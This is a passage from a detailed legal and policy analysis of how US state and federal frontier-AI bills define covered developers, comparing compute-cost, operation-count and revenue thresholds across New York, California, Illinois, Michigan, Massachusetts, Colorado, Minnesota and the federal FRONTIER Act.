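Under the New York State Senate's S. 8828, a frontier model must first be a foundation model, meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences would probably fall outside the law even if its training used 10^27 operations, although biological weapons are one of the main risks the law addresses.

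A frontier developer must also be a "person". The term includes individuals, companies and groups acting together, and its definition ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so a government laboratory would probably not count.

For the upper tier, the law adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. The sales of a parent company, or of a sister company in an unrelated business, therefore count, but those of an investor with a large stake and no control do not. Because the test uses revenue rather than profit, a company that loses billions of dollars a year is still a large frontier developer if its sales are high enough.

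Removing the cost test brought more models under the law, such as one trained in 8-bit arithmetic with slightly more than 10^26 operations for just under $100 million.

Morrison Foerster writes that the amendment narrows the group of developers with the additional duties. The Future of Privacy Forum is more cautious, saying the old threshold covered a different and "potentially broader" set of companies. Both descriptions are reasonable because more developers can now fall under some part of the law, but a developer that has spent heavily and sold little no longer has the main duties.

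The switch also changes how the law treats smaller companies that become able to afford 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper. A cost test would have excluded them, while the 2026 law covers them but places few requirements on them.

### Fine-tuned models

The operation count includes fine-tuning and other material modifications after the original training run, so a small update can push a developer's own model over the threshold.

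The rule is harder to apply when a company fine-tunes someone else's model. A startup might download an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and use 10^22 more to adapt it. The adapted model appears to be a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing "the person has used", and the startup used only 10^22 operations, so on the natural reading it is not a frontier developer.

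A regulator could argue that the compute from the original training run counts toward the startup's total, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the definition that contains the counting rule. Under that reading, anyone who spends $25 adapting a large open model would be a frontier developer, which lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended. The reading is also hard to reconcile with Davis Wright Tremaine's advice that the law doesn't cover companies building applications on other developers' models.

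The natural reading also leaves a gap. If one company trains an open model with 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 6 × 10^25 more, the resulting model has a total of 1.2 × 10^26 and is probably a frontier model. But neither company used enough computing to be a frontier developer, so nobody has any duties for it. Few companies would use that much computing on another developer's model today, but this could become more common as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training.

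A company that is already a frontier developer because of its own model must publish a transparency report before releasing "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The clause doesn't require the existing model to be the company's own, so a leading lab that heavily modified and released a rival's open model would probably have to publish a report, while a startup that released the same thing would not.

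### Distilled models

The 2026 law applies its general count of computing operations to distilled models, which are new, smaller models trained on a larger model's answers. That count excludes the larger model's operations, so a distilled model usually falls far below the threshold.

The result might change if the developer made the small model by cutting down the large one. Engineers can remove some of a model's weights and train the rest to recover the lost ability, often using the full model's answers as a guide. This process looks like a material modification of an earlier foundation model, so the large model's operations would count. If the large model took 2.4 × 10^26 operations and the retraining took 10^24, the total would be 2.41 × 10^26. Two models of the same size and ability could therefore have different legal status depending on how their developers made them.

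The amendment also removed the June bill's rule on reporting unauthorized use of a frontier model, which might have applied to large-scale copying. The new list of incidents covers unauthorized access to a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A rival that collects millions of a model's answers does not access its weights, so the developer would have no incident to report unless a catastrophe followed.

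### Duties without fines

The attorney general's fines apply only to large frontier developers. A developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or not following its own safety framework.

The law preserves remedies under other statutes, so the attorney general might still be able to act against a smaller developer that hid an incident. California's penalties are lower, at up to $1 million per violation, even for repeat offenses.

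The new office can also fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a required disclosure statement, after notice and a hearing. A full year of refusal would cost $365,000, or less than a tenth of a percent of the smallest revenue that puts a company in the upper tier. (The clause refers to a "large frontier model", a term that the law never defines. It presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.)

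### The case for revenue

Supporters of the change mainly wanted New York to match California. Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, argued that California was already implementing its framework and that a similar law in New York would create "a national standard". After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step away from a patchwork of state rules and toward clearer expectations for companies operating in several states.

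Because the thresholds match, a company can work out its status once for both states. Under the June bill, it would have needed a separate estimate of compute cost for New York and might have found that it was a large developer in only one state. The benefit is modest because the duties still differ. A company must be able to report within 72 hours in New York, though California allows 15 days, and only New York requires it to register.

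Lapowsky's more basic objection is that a close copy of SB 53 would add little except a second attorney general who could punish violations, because the largest developers already had to meet SB 53's requirements in California. The provisions that lawmakers won back partly address this objection, but they also make the two laws less uniform.

Revenue is easier to establish than compute cost. Companies already calculate it for their accounts and taxes, and outside auditors check it at listed companies and many private ones. A revenue test also avoids the disputes over chip prices and final training runs. However, the 2026 law does not define "gross revenues", and private companies need not publish their accounts.

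High revenue also shows more directly than high training costs that a company can afford to comply. The $500 million threshold is not adjusted for inflation, so the law will gradually cover smaller companies. If prices rise 3 percent a year, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $372 million in today's money.

### The case against revenue

A laboratory can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. City & State makes this point about companies that raise millions or billions of dollars from investors but have little or no revenue. Lapowsky also points out that the June bill's main provisions would have applied to developers that had built powerful models before earning much revenue.

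A laboratory could raise $4 billion, spend $400 million of it on one training run and have no customers. Under the June bill, it would have been a large developer and would have had to write a safety protocol and test the model before deploying it. Under the 2026 law, it is in the lower tier. If it keeps the model for its own use, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because that duty applies only when a developer releases a model to others. Only large frontier developers must provide quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, though that duty would suit such a laboratory well.

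The test also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company with $300 million in revenue in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would stay in the lower tier until the end of 2027. Sales can grow that quickly at a successful AI company, which could therefore release its first very capable model while still in the lower tier.

These objections are strong in principle, but they probably concern few companies. The best-known developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sell their models widely and earn far more than $500 million. Even a laboratory with no sales must report critical incidents, so the state would have some information about it. The bigger problem is that New York and California now exempt the same companies from their laws' main duties, whereas a cost test in New York would have covered some of the developers that California's revenue test misses.

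Critics also said that the change favored Chinese developers. City & State and Route Fifty report that a revenue threshold would exclude companies in countries such as China that build powerful models but earn less. One of Lapowsky's sources said of the dropped distillation rule that Hochul's draft had "just let China off the hook".

The criticism overstates what the June bill would have done, since DeepSeek would probably not have met the bill's $100 million aggregate test. A revenue test can also easily cover a Chinese conglomerate, because it counts the sales of every affiliate. The critics are right about a narrower group of Chinese developers, those with large training budgets, low sales and no rich parent company.

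### What the new office can change

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) can make rules to implement New York's law "as needed". Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with California, where the agency in charge has no such broad power. But nothing in New York's law expressly lets DIGIT change either threshold, and the legislature would have to enact any change the office recommends. California's Department of Technology can also only recommend new definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

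DIGIT may still have considerable influence over who must do what. It could issue a rule on how to count operations when one company modifies another's model, or on what counts as gross revenue. The law also lets it "consider" further reporting and publication requirements, which Morrison Foerster takes to mean that it may impose them. Because the law does not restrict these requirements to large frontier developers, DIGIT could try to ask more of smaller developers without changing either threshold, though the attorney general's fines would still apply only to the larger ones.

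The office was very new in late 2026. On 21 September, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes.

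Large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. They will have to renew their disclosure statements every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

Smaller frontier developers do not register, so the state will have no comparable list of them. The law also does not specifically require a disclosure statement to include a company's revenue or the operation count of its models. DIGIT can ask for more information on the form, but a company that wrongly believes it is below either threshold will not fill it in.

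## Which other states proposed a dollar test?

Legislators in Massachusetts, Illinois, Colorado and Michigan introduced five bills whose coverage depended on the cost of computing. None has become law. Three predate New York's RAISE Act, introduced in March 2025. Only the Massachusetts bill required both a dollar figure and 10^26 operations, as New York did. Three bills used only a dollar figure. For one Illinois bill, either threshold was enough, but its purpose was to protect AI companies from lawsuits. A Minnesota bill has the RAISE Act's name and most of its duties but no thresholds.

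### Massachusetts

Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold filed S 37, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), on 17 January 2025, less than four months after Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. The bill covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. SB 1047's final text used the same figures. Finegold's bill adjusted the dollar amounts each year for consumer prices in Boston, while SB 1047 used California's index.

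The bill also applied some duties to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent these from causing mass casualties or comparable harm. A distilled model is not a copy of its teacher, so this rule would not have applied to it.

The Massachusetts legislature's technology committee replaced the bill on 16 October 2025, 17 days after California Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The replacement, S 2630, dropped the cost test and instead used thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue to determine which developers it covered. New York Governor Hochul sent a draft making the same change about two months later. S 2630 went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means.

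### Dollars alone

Legislators in Illinois and Colorado introduced bills four days apart with the same basic test of at least $100 million in computing costs for one foundation model. Neither bill included a threshold based on the number of computing operations.

Representative Daniel Didech introduced Illinois HB 3506 on 7 February 2025, according to LegiPlex's *Illinois House Bill HB3506* (2025). The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, would have made developers publish a safety protocol, report on their risk assessments every 90 days and hire an outside auditor every year. Representatives Rutinel and Soper introduced HB25-1212, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Public Safety Protection from the Risks of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), on 11 February. It would have barred developers from retaliating against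 workers who reported risks to public safety, so its dollar figure would have determined which workers were protected.

In March, legislators in Colorado and Illinois replaced the single figure with two. The Colorado General Assembly's committee text set minimums of $20 million on one model within the last five years and $100 million in total within any 12 months of those five years. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), which Didech filed on 18 March, set minimums of $5 million on one model and $100 million in total within the last 12 months.

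Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced Michigan's HB 4668 on 24 June with the same two dollar thresholds as the Illinois bill. The Michigan Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025) defines a large developer as a company that meets both. The $5 million threshold has no time limit, while the $100 million threshold covers only the previous 12 months.

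Four invented companies show how the tests differ:

| Company's models | One model at $100 million (Illinois and Colorado as introduced) | Colorado as amended | Illinois as amended, and Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $150 million model two years ago, none since | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Five $25 million models in the past year | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Thirty $4 million models in the past year | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
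| Three $60 million models, 18 months apart | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The change brought in companies that spread their spending over several models. The $5 million condition hardly matters, because a company that spends $100 million in a year could fail it only by developing more than twenty models. Colorado's $20 million condition would have excluded more companies, such as one that spent $18 million on each of six models.

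The 12-month limit in Michigan's bill is a bigger weakness, because a company that stopped training for a little over a year would no longer have duties under the bill, even if millions of people still used its most capable model. Colorado's five-year period largely avoided this problem, and New York's $100 million aggregate test had no time limit.

These tests have no operation count, so a company can meet them well below 10^26 operations. At October 2026's H100 price of $2.74 an hour, $100 million buys about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization. If the price halved, the same money would buy 1.04 × 10^26, so falling prices would loosen these tests too.

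None of these three bills has a distillation rule, but one is less necessary in them than it was in New York's. Michigan's duties apply to a large developer's foundation models in general, with no minimum cost for each model. They would therefore cover a leading lab's $1 million student model, although the lab's protocol could explain why it excludes models that pose little risk. A startup that made the same model by distillation would have no duties.

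### What Michigan's bill counts as cost

Michigan's bill values computing at US cloud prices "at the time that the computing power was used", whereas New York's rule fixed the price when training started. Under Michigan's method, if prices rise during training, only the hours used after the rise cost more.

The Michigan bill counts the cost of the computing with which a company "developed" its models, not just the cost of a final training run, so it could include failed runs and experiments. Counting those would probably make the Chinese company Z.ai a large developer, although its final runs cost far less than $100 million.

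The bill also does not say how to treat a training run that lasts longer than a year, or one that begins before the 12 months and continues into them. A regulator could count only the computing used within the period, or the whole cost of any model finished in it.

### Support, opposition and errors in Michigan

Michigan's bill had supporters in both parties, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025). Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told the House Judiciary Committee that the largest companies already wrote safety protocols voluntarily. According to Nichols, Doris wanted a law to stop them from cutting corners as competition grew.

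The committee approved the bill unchanged on 10 September 2025. MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025) records that it went to the Communications and Technology Committee the next day and to the Regulatory Reform Committee a week later. By 19 March 2026 it had returned to Communications and Technology, according to LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025). The House has not voted on it.

The Mackinac Center, a free-market research institute in Michigan, predicted that HB 4668 and a companion bill on AI crime would drive AI development out of the state. But HB 4668's definition of a large developer does not depend on where the company is, so a company would not escape it by moving. The institute also warned of class actions over breaches of HB 4668, but the bill leaves enforcement of its safety duties to the attorney general and creates a right to sue only for employees who suffer retaliation.

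The Michigan Chamber of Commerce, which the institute quotes, called the bill's requirements overly burdensome and warned that separate state laws would create a patchwork. The thresholds support that warning, since a company that had trained one $150 million model two years earlier could have been a large developer under New York's 2025 bill but not under Michigan's.

The MIRS news article *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI* makes the bill look much broader than it is. It describes large developers as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on foundation models *or* $5 million on one model, which would cover any company with a single $5 million model. The bill requires both, as the House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), a summary for legislators, correctly states. But in describing the harm the bill is meant to prevent, that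 summary gives the property-damage figure as $1 million, when the bill says $1 billion.

### How the Illinois and Colorado bills ended

Didech's HB 3506 passed a House committee on 20 March 2025. He then eased its requirements but kept the cost test. The Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), filed on 8 April, required risk reports every 180 days, half as often as before. It also let a developer keep its audit report private as long as the attorney general could inspect it. The House sent the bill back to committee on 11 April. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) still listed it as active in March 2026.

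The Colorado General Assembly's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that the House Judiciary Committee approved the amended bill by 7 votes to 3 on 4 March 2025. The House then postponed debate several times, and the bill failed in May without a floor vote.

Business groups and Governor Jared Polis's administration had opposed the Colorado bill. Law Week Colorado's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Protect Whistleblowers at Large Artificial Intelligence Companies* quotes Michael McReynolds of the governor's technology office as saying that the definition of a foundation model could take in many harmless applications. He was right that the definition was broad, and the committee made it broader by deleting a condition about how the model was trained. But the dollar test would have excluded nearly every company that makes such applications, because few spend $100 million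 a year on training models.

### A wider test that protects developers

Senator Bill Cunningham filed Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on 4 February 2026. The bill defines a frontier model as one that either took more than 10^26 operations to train or has a compute cost above $100 million. It therefore covers models above that cost that took fewer than 10^26 operations, which New York's main test left out.

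A wider definition in SB 3444 would protect more companies from liability, whereas in most of these bills it would impose duties on more companies. Under SB 3444, the developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A harm is critical if it kills or seriously injures 100 or more people, or causes property damage of $1 billion or more, through certain weapons or through a model committing a crime on its own. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the model. It could also qualify in other ways, such as by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules.

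Because the protection covers only critical harms, a developer could be liable if its model helped someone kill 20 people with a chemical weapon, but not if the weapon killed 200.

SB 3444 doesn't define "compute cost" or specify whose prices to use, which date's prices apply, or whether failed runs count. A low estimate would have helped developers under New York's 2025 bill, but under SB 3444 a company facing a lawsuit would want a high one. A developer that paid $70 million for computing with a list price of $120 million would argue for the list price, and the victims' lawyers would argue for the amount it paid.

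This bill also lacks a distillation rule, and in this case the omission disadvantages small developers. A startup that distilled a model for $10 million could publish the same documents as a leading lab and still have no protection.

OpenAI supported SB 3444. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said the approach would reduce serious risks while getting the technology to businesses "small and big" (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*). Anthropic opposed the bill and backed SB 3261, which would require published safety and child-protection plans. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

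Two law professors also criticized the bill in Munis's article. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that under the law on highly dangerous activities, a victim would not normally need to prove the defendant's intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement. The bill's text supports him, since the protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of the company's testing and safeguards. A company that published no protocol would keep its ordinary liability.

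Cunningham chaired the subcommittee that held hearings on the state's AI bills, according to Cutinello's *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the deadline for his bill three times and returned it to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. Illinois passed SB 315 instead.

### Minnesota's RAISE Act

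Senator Erin Maye Quade introduced Minnesota's SF 4509, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* (2026), on 17 March 2026. The bill has the same name as New York's law and closely follows the B print, the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. Like the B print, and unlike earlier prints, it uses the phrase "no meaningful human intervention", counts known cases of critical harm as safety incidents, and has no audit or whistleblower section. It also has the deployment ban and the maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, neither of which New York kept when it amended its law in 2026.

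The timing helps explain the choice. New York's legislature had finished passing the amendment only six days earlier, and Hochul did not sign it for another ten days, according to the dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. At that point, the signed version was still the June text.

Maye Quade's bill left out the operation count, the cost test and the aggregate test. It defines a developer as anyone who "has trained at least one artificial intelligence model", and its definition of a model includes systems that use statistical techniques. A shopkeeper who trained a small program to predict sales could have to write a safety protocol, publish it and send it to the attorney general before using the program. Alex Bores's defense of the New York bill, that ordinary software fell far below its thresholds, would not apply to Maye Quade's bill.

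The bill is also stricter in other ways. Critical harm starts at 25 people or $1 million in damage, and injured people could sue, which New York's bill did not allow. The drafters may have left out the thresholds deliberately or by mistake. FastDemocracy's *SF 4509* (2026) records no votes on the bill, and the last action it lists is from April 2026, when a second senator was added as an author.

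### Who copied whom?

Only Minnesota's bill openly acknowledges its model, by using the name. For the others, the evidence is in the wording and the dates.

Two Massachusetts bills copied California legislation. S 37 has SB 1047's thresholds and its terms, such as "covered model" and "covered model derivative". S 2630 has SB 53's two tiers of developer, 15-day deadline for incident reports and $1 million maximum fine. Its chapter on frontier models even keeps California's term "the Legislature", although the bill's opening section uses the Massachusetts term, "general court".

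The link between Michigan and Illinois is nearly as clear. Michigan's bill lists twelve things that a safety protocol must describe, and Didech's March amendment lists the same twelve in the same order. Both texts require a report every 90 days that covers the period from 120 to 30 days before publication. Michigan's bill also requires developers to publish their audits. Didech had removed that requirement and the 90-day schedule in April, so Michigan's drafters probably worked from his March text or from a template that both states used.

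Colorado's bill may have drawn on the same template. As introduced, it defined a foundation model with the same three conditions as the Illinois bill, and in March legislators in both states deleted the condition on training by "self-supervision". Colorado's February text measured cost by "the average cost of an equivalent amount of cloud computing", and Didech's first amendment later used the same phrase. The bills in all three states also entitle anonymous whistleblowers to monthly updates and require developers to keep the records for seven years.

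No sponsor appears on bills in more than one of these states. An advocacy group could have supplied the shared text, but the evidence does not identify one. The Secure AI Project testified in support of the Michigan bill, but its testimony does not show that it wrote the bill.

New York's influence on these three bills is harder to establish. *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and 'critical harm' measures in Lansing* (2025) says that Michigan's bill "shares many similarities with the RAISE Act". The two bills do share general aims, and New York's original print also contained both the $5 million and $100 million figures. But Michigan's bill has no operation count. It also includes the separate $5 million condition, the audit and the employee protections, all of which New York's sponsors had removed about two weeks before Lightner introduced the Michigan bill.

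The dates also leave the test's origin unclear. An MIT Technology Review article saved by Longterm Wiki shows that Bores's plans were public by 9 January 2025, before legislators filed any of these bills. He had also sent drafts to AI companies in 2024. But Colorado's committee adopted its two-part dollar test on 4 March, one day before Bores introduced the RAISE Act, so it could not have copied the test from the published bill. The committee might have seen a draft, or the sponsors in both states might have taken advice from the same people.

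Like New York's June 2025 text, SB 3444 also uses the terms "compute cost" and "safety and security protocol", and its definition of critical harm requires "no meaningful human intervention". Its drafters seem to have borrowed New York's vocabulary for a bill with nearly the opposite purpose.

Other states may have proposed cost tests too. In March 2026, IAPP's tracker listed active bills in ten states with provisions specifically for foundation, frontier or general-purpose models, but it does not record their thresholds and omits SB 3444. The Louisiana Legislature's *Digest SB 474* (2026) lists a definition of "knowledge distillation", a term from New York's 2025 bill, but gives no operation count or dollar threshold.

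| Bill | Sponsor and date | Test | Distilled or modified models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts S 37 | Finegold, 17 January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations *and* more than $100 million for one model | No distillation rule; fine-tuned models covered from 3 × 10^25 operations *and* above $10 million; copies count as derivatives | Committee replaced the cost test with a revenue test in October 2025 |
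| Illinois HB 3506 | Didech, 7 February 2025 | Introduced: at least $100 million for one model. Amended: at least $5 million for one model *and* $100 million in the last 12 months | No separate rule | Returned to committee in April 2025 |
| Colorado HB25-1212 | Rutinel and Soper, 11 February 2025 | Introduced: at least $100 million for one model. Amended: at least $20 million for one model in five years *and* $100 million within any 12 months of that period | No separate rule | Lost in May 2025 |
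| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Bores and Gounardes, March 2025 | More than 10^26 operations *and* more than $100 million for one model; developer must also have spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models | Distilled models covered above $5 million | Signed in December 2025, replaced in March 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Lightner, 24 June 2025 | At least $5 million for one model *and* $100 million in the last 12 months | No separate rule | In a House committee as of March 2026 |
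| Illinois SB 3444 | Cunningham, 4 February 2026 | More than 10^26 operations *or* more than $100 million for one model | No separate rule | Returned to the Assignments Committee in May 2026 |
| Minnesota SF 4509 | Maye Quade, 17 March 2026 | None; anyone who has trained an AI model | No separate rule needed | No recorded vote |

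## What did Illinois and Congress write in 2026?

In July 2026 Illinois enacted a frontier AI law with no cost test and the same thresholds as New York and California (10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue). In Congress, a June draft also relied on revenue, but a July bill called the FRONTIER Act revived a spending test. It would count everything a company spends on developing AI over three years, whereas New York's 2025 bill counted only spending on computing for final training runs. Both federal proposals would stop states from enforcing much of their own frontier AI laws. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

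### How Illinois left the cost test behind

Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of the Illinois law, had used a cost test in his HB 3506 a year earlier. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, started with California's two tiers instead. Her *AI Safety Measures Act* (SB 3312, Illinois General Assembly, 2026), filed on 3 February, already distinguished "frontier developers" from "large frontier developers".

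Lawmakers then moved the proposal into an older bill, SB 315. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, records that a floor amendment replaced that bill's entire text before the Senate passed it on 21 May. SB 3312 went back to the Assignments Committee the next day. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July.

The sponsors probably dropped the cost test to match California and New York. This is an inference, because their published remarks at the signing were about the harm AI could do and did not mention thresholds. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, enough to create a national standard without Congress. With a cost test, companies would have needed a separate calculation for Illinois. Didech did keep the yearly outside audit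 that HB 3506 had required.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, though they had taken opposite sides on the liability bill, SB 3444. According to Illinois Senate Democrats, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said his company was the first AI lab to support SB 315. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that the company preferred federal rules but saw a role for the three states in "advancing aligned frameworks". The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

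### Who needs an audit from 2028?

Illinois's SB 315, now called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives every frontier developer the same basic reporting duties as New York's law. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, counting their affiliates, must also hire an outside auditor each year. Developers with less revenue need no audit, however capable their models are.

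The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later. If a company has already trained a frontier model and its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029 and needs an auditor from 1 April. A company that already has the revenue can qualify on any day of the year, because it becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run.

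Illinois has adopted an audit requirement much like the one New York's sponsors cut from the RAISE Act in June 2025, but applies it based on revenue instead of compute cost. California and New York don't require audits.

The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

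TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection has some merit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that few firms will qualify at first, since financial auditors may lack AI safety expertise and AI researchers may lack auditing experience.

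Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company with a weak safety framework could pass the audit while its model remained dangerous. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework and the law's other publication rules.

Dougherty misstates the revenue threshold and the audit requirement. Dougherty applies the $500 million test to the revenue a *model* generates, but the law counts all revenue of the developer and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to AI. Dougherty also writes that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, but the 2026 New York law requires none.

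### The June draft and its $50 million floor

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It kept the states' definition of a large frontier developer, which requires more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The draft would have required large developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit them every six months.

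The draft also added a revenue test to the lower tier. A company would have counted as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $50 million in the preceding year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws have no such minimum.

That floor would have worsened the main weakness of a revenue test. In New York and Illinois, a laboratory with no customers must at least report critical incidents. Under the federal draft, neither that laboratory nor a startup with $40 million in sales would have had any duties as a frontier developer, whatever models they had trained.

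An AI safety group told Roll Call that a bipartisan AI draft proposing a three-year preemption of state laws did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

### The FRONTIER Act's spending test

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) removed the $50 million floor from the lowest tier and defined the upper tiers by both revenue and spending.

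| Tier, for companies that train past 10^26 operations | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | The above, plus a published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
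| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The above, plus assessments by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

A company must meet both the revenue and the AI spending thresholds to enter a tier. The thresholds are three-year totals that include affiliates, so the large tier starts at an average of about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year. Almost any company that spends that much on AI and sells anything will meet the revenue threshold, so its tier will depend on spending in most cases. *FRONTIER Act*, from the bill tracker PRIA, gives only the revenue figures in its opening summary, which makes the middle tier appear to cover quite small firms.

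The top tier partly addresses Wisor's concern about audits. The yearly compliance audit covers whether a large developer follows its framework, as in Illinois. For a very large developer, the licensed verifier must also judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

### How total spending differs from the cost of one run

The FRONTIER Act counts a company's "AI-related development expenditures", meaning money it has paid or owes for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. This is broader than the cost of computing for one final training run. It would include failed runs and experiments, and almost certainly researchers' salaries and data. It also covers work on smaller models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

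Suppose a company with $80 million in revenue spends $1.5 billion on AI development over three years, and the final training run for its best model uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations and costs $60 million in compute. The model would not be a frontier model under New York's 2025 bill, and the company would have no duties if it had no other models that qualified, but the FRONTIER Act would classify the company as a large frontier developer.

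Measuring total spending addresses the main weakness of New York's test, which is that the cost of one training run is a poor guide to a company's size. When computing gets cheaper, a company that uses the savings for more experiments still spends the same total. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model also doesn't depend on its dollar figures, so cheaper computing could move a company to a lower tier but could not exempt it from the law.

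A developer that stopped training would also stay covered longer under the three-year period than under the 12-month tests in Michigan's bill and Didech's amended HB 3506.

Counting real payments removes the arguments over cloud prices and where a final run begins, but it creates others:

- **Shared computers.** A company may use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. Only the part "attributable" to development counts, and the bill has no formula for dividing the cost.
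- **Buying and renting.** Spending counts whether or not accountants spread it over several years. A company that buys $1.2 billion of chips for training would therefore probably pass $1 billion at once. A rival that rents the same capacity for $300 million a year would reach only $900 million in three years. New York's cloud-price rule treated owners and renters alike.
- **Old purchases.** The chips' price would drop out of the total after 36 months, even if the company still trained models on them.
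- **Safety work.** Security and evaluation count as development. A company at $980 million that spent another $25 million on safety testing would move into the large tier.

A laboratory with no sales would still avoid the upper tiers, because it would not meet the revenue condition however much it spent. But it would have more duties than under the June draft and be more exposed to fines than in New York. The FRONTIER Act's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day applies to any frontier developer that breaks the transparency and reporting rules, while New York's attorney general can seek fines under the state's law only from large frontier developers.

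### Thresholds that can only rise

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the FRONTIER Act's thresholds at least every two years. The official could raise the operation count, revenue figures and spending figures, but could not lower them.

That limit conflicts with the bill's instructions. The under secretary must set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If better algorithms made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, covering it would require a lower operation count, which only Congress could set. California's SB 1047 would have let an agency lower its operation count.

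A change would apply no sooner than 180 days after publication. (The clause also refers to lettered subsections of the definitions, which the bill numbers instead. The letters match the order of the definitions, so the intended meaning is clear.)

### Distilled models in an emergency

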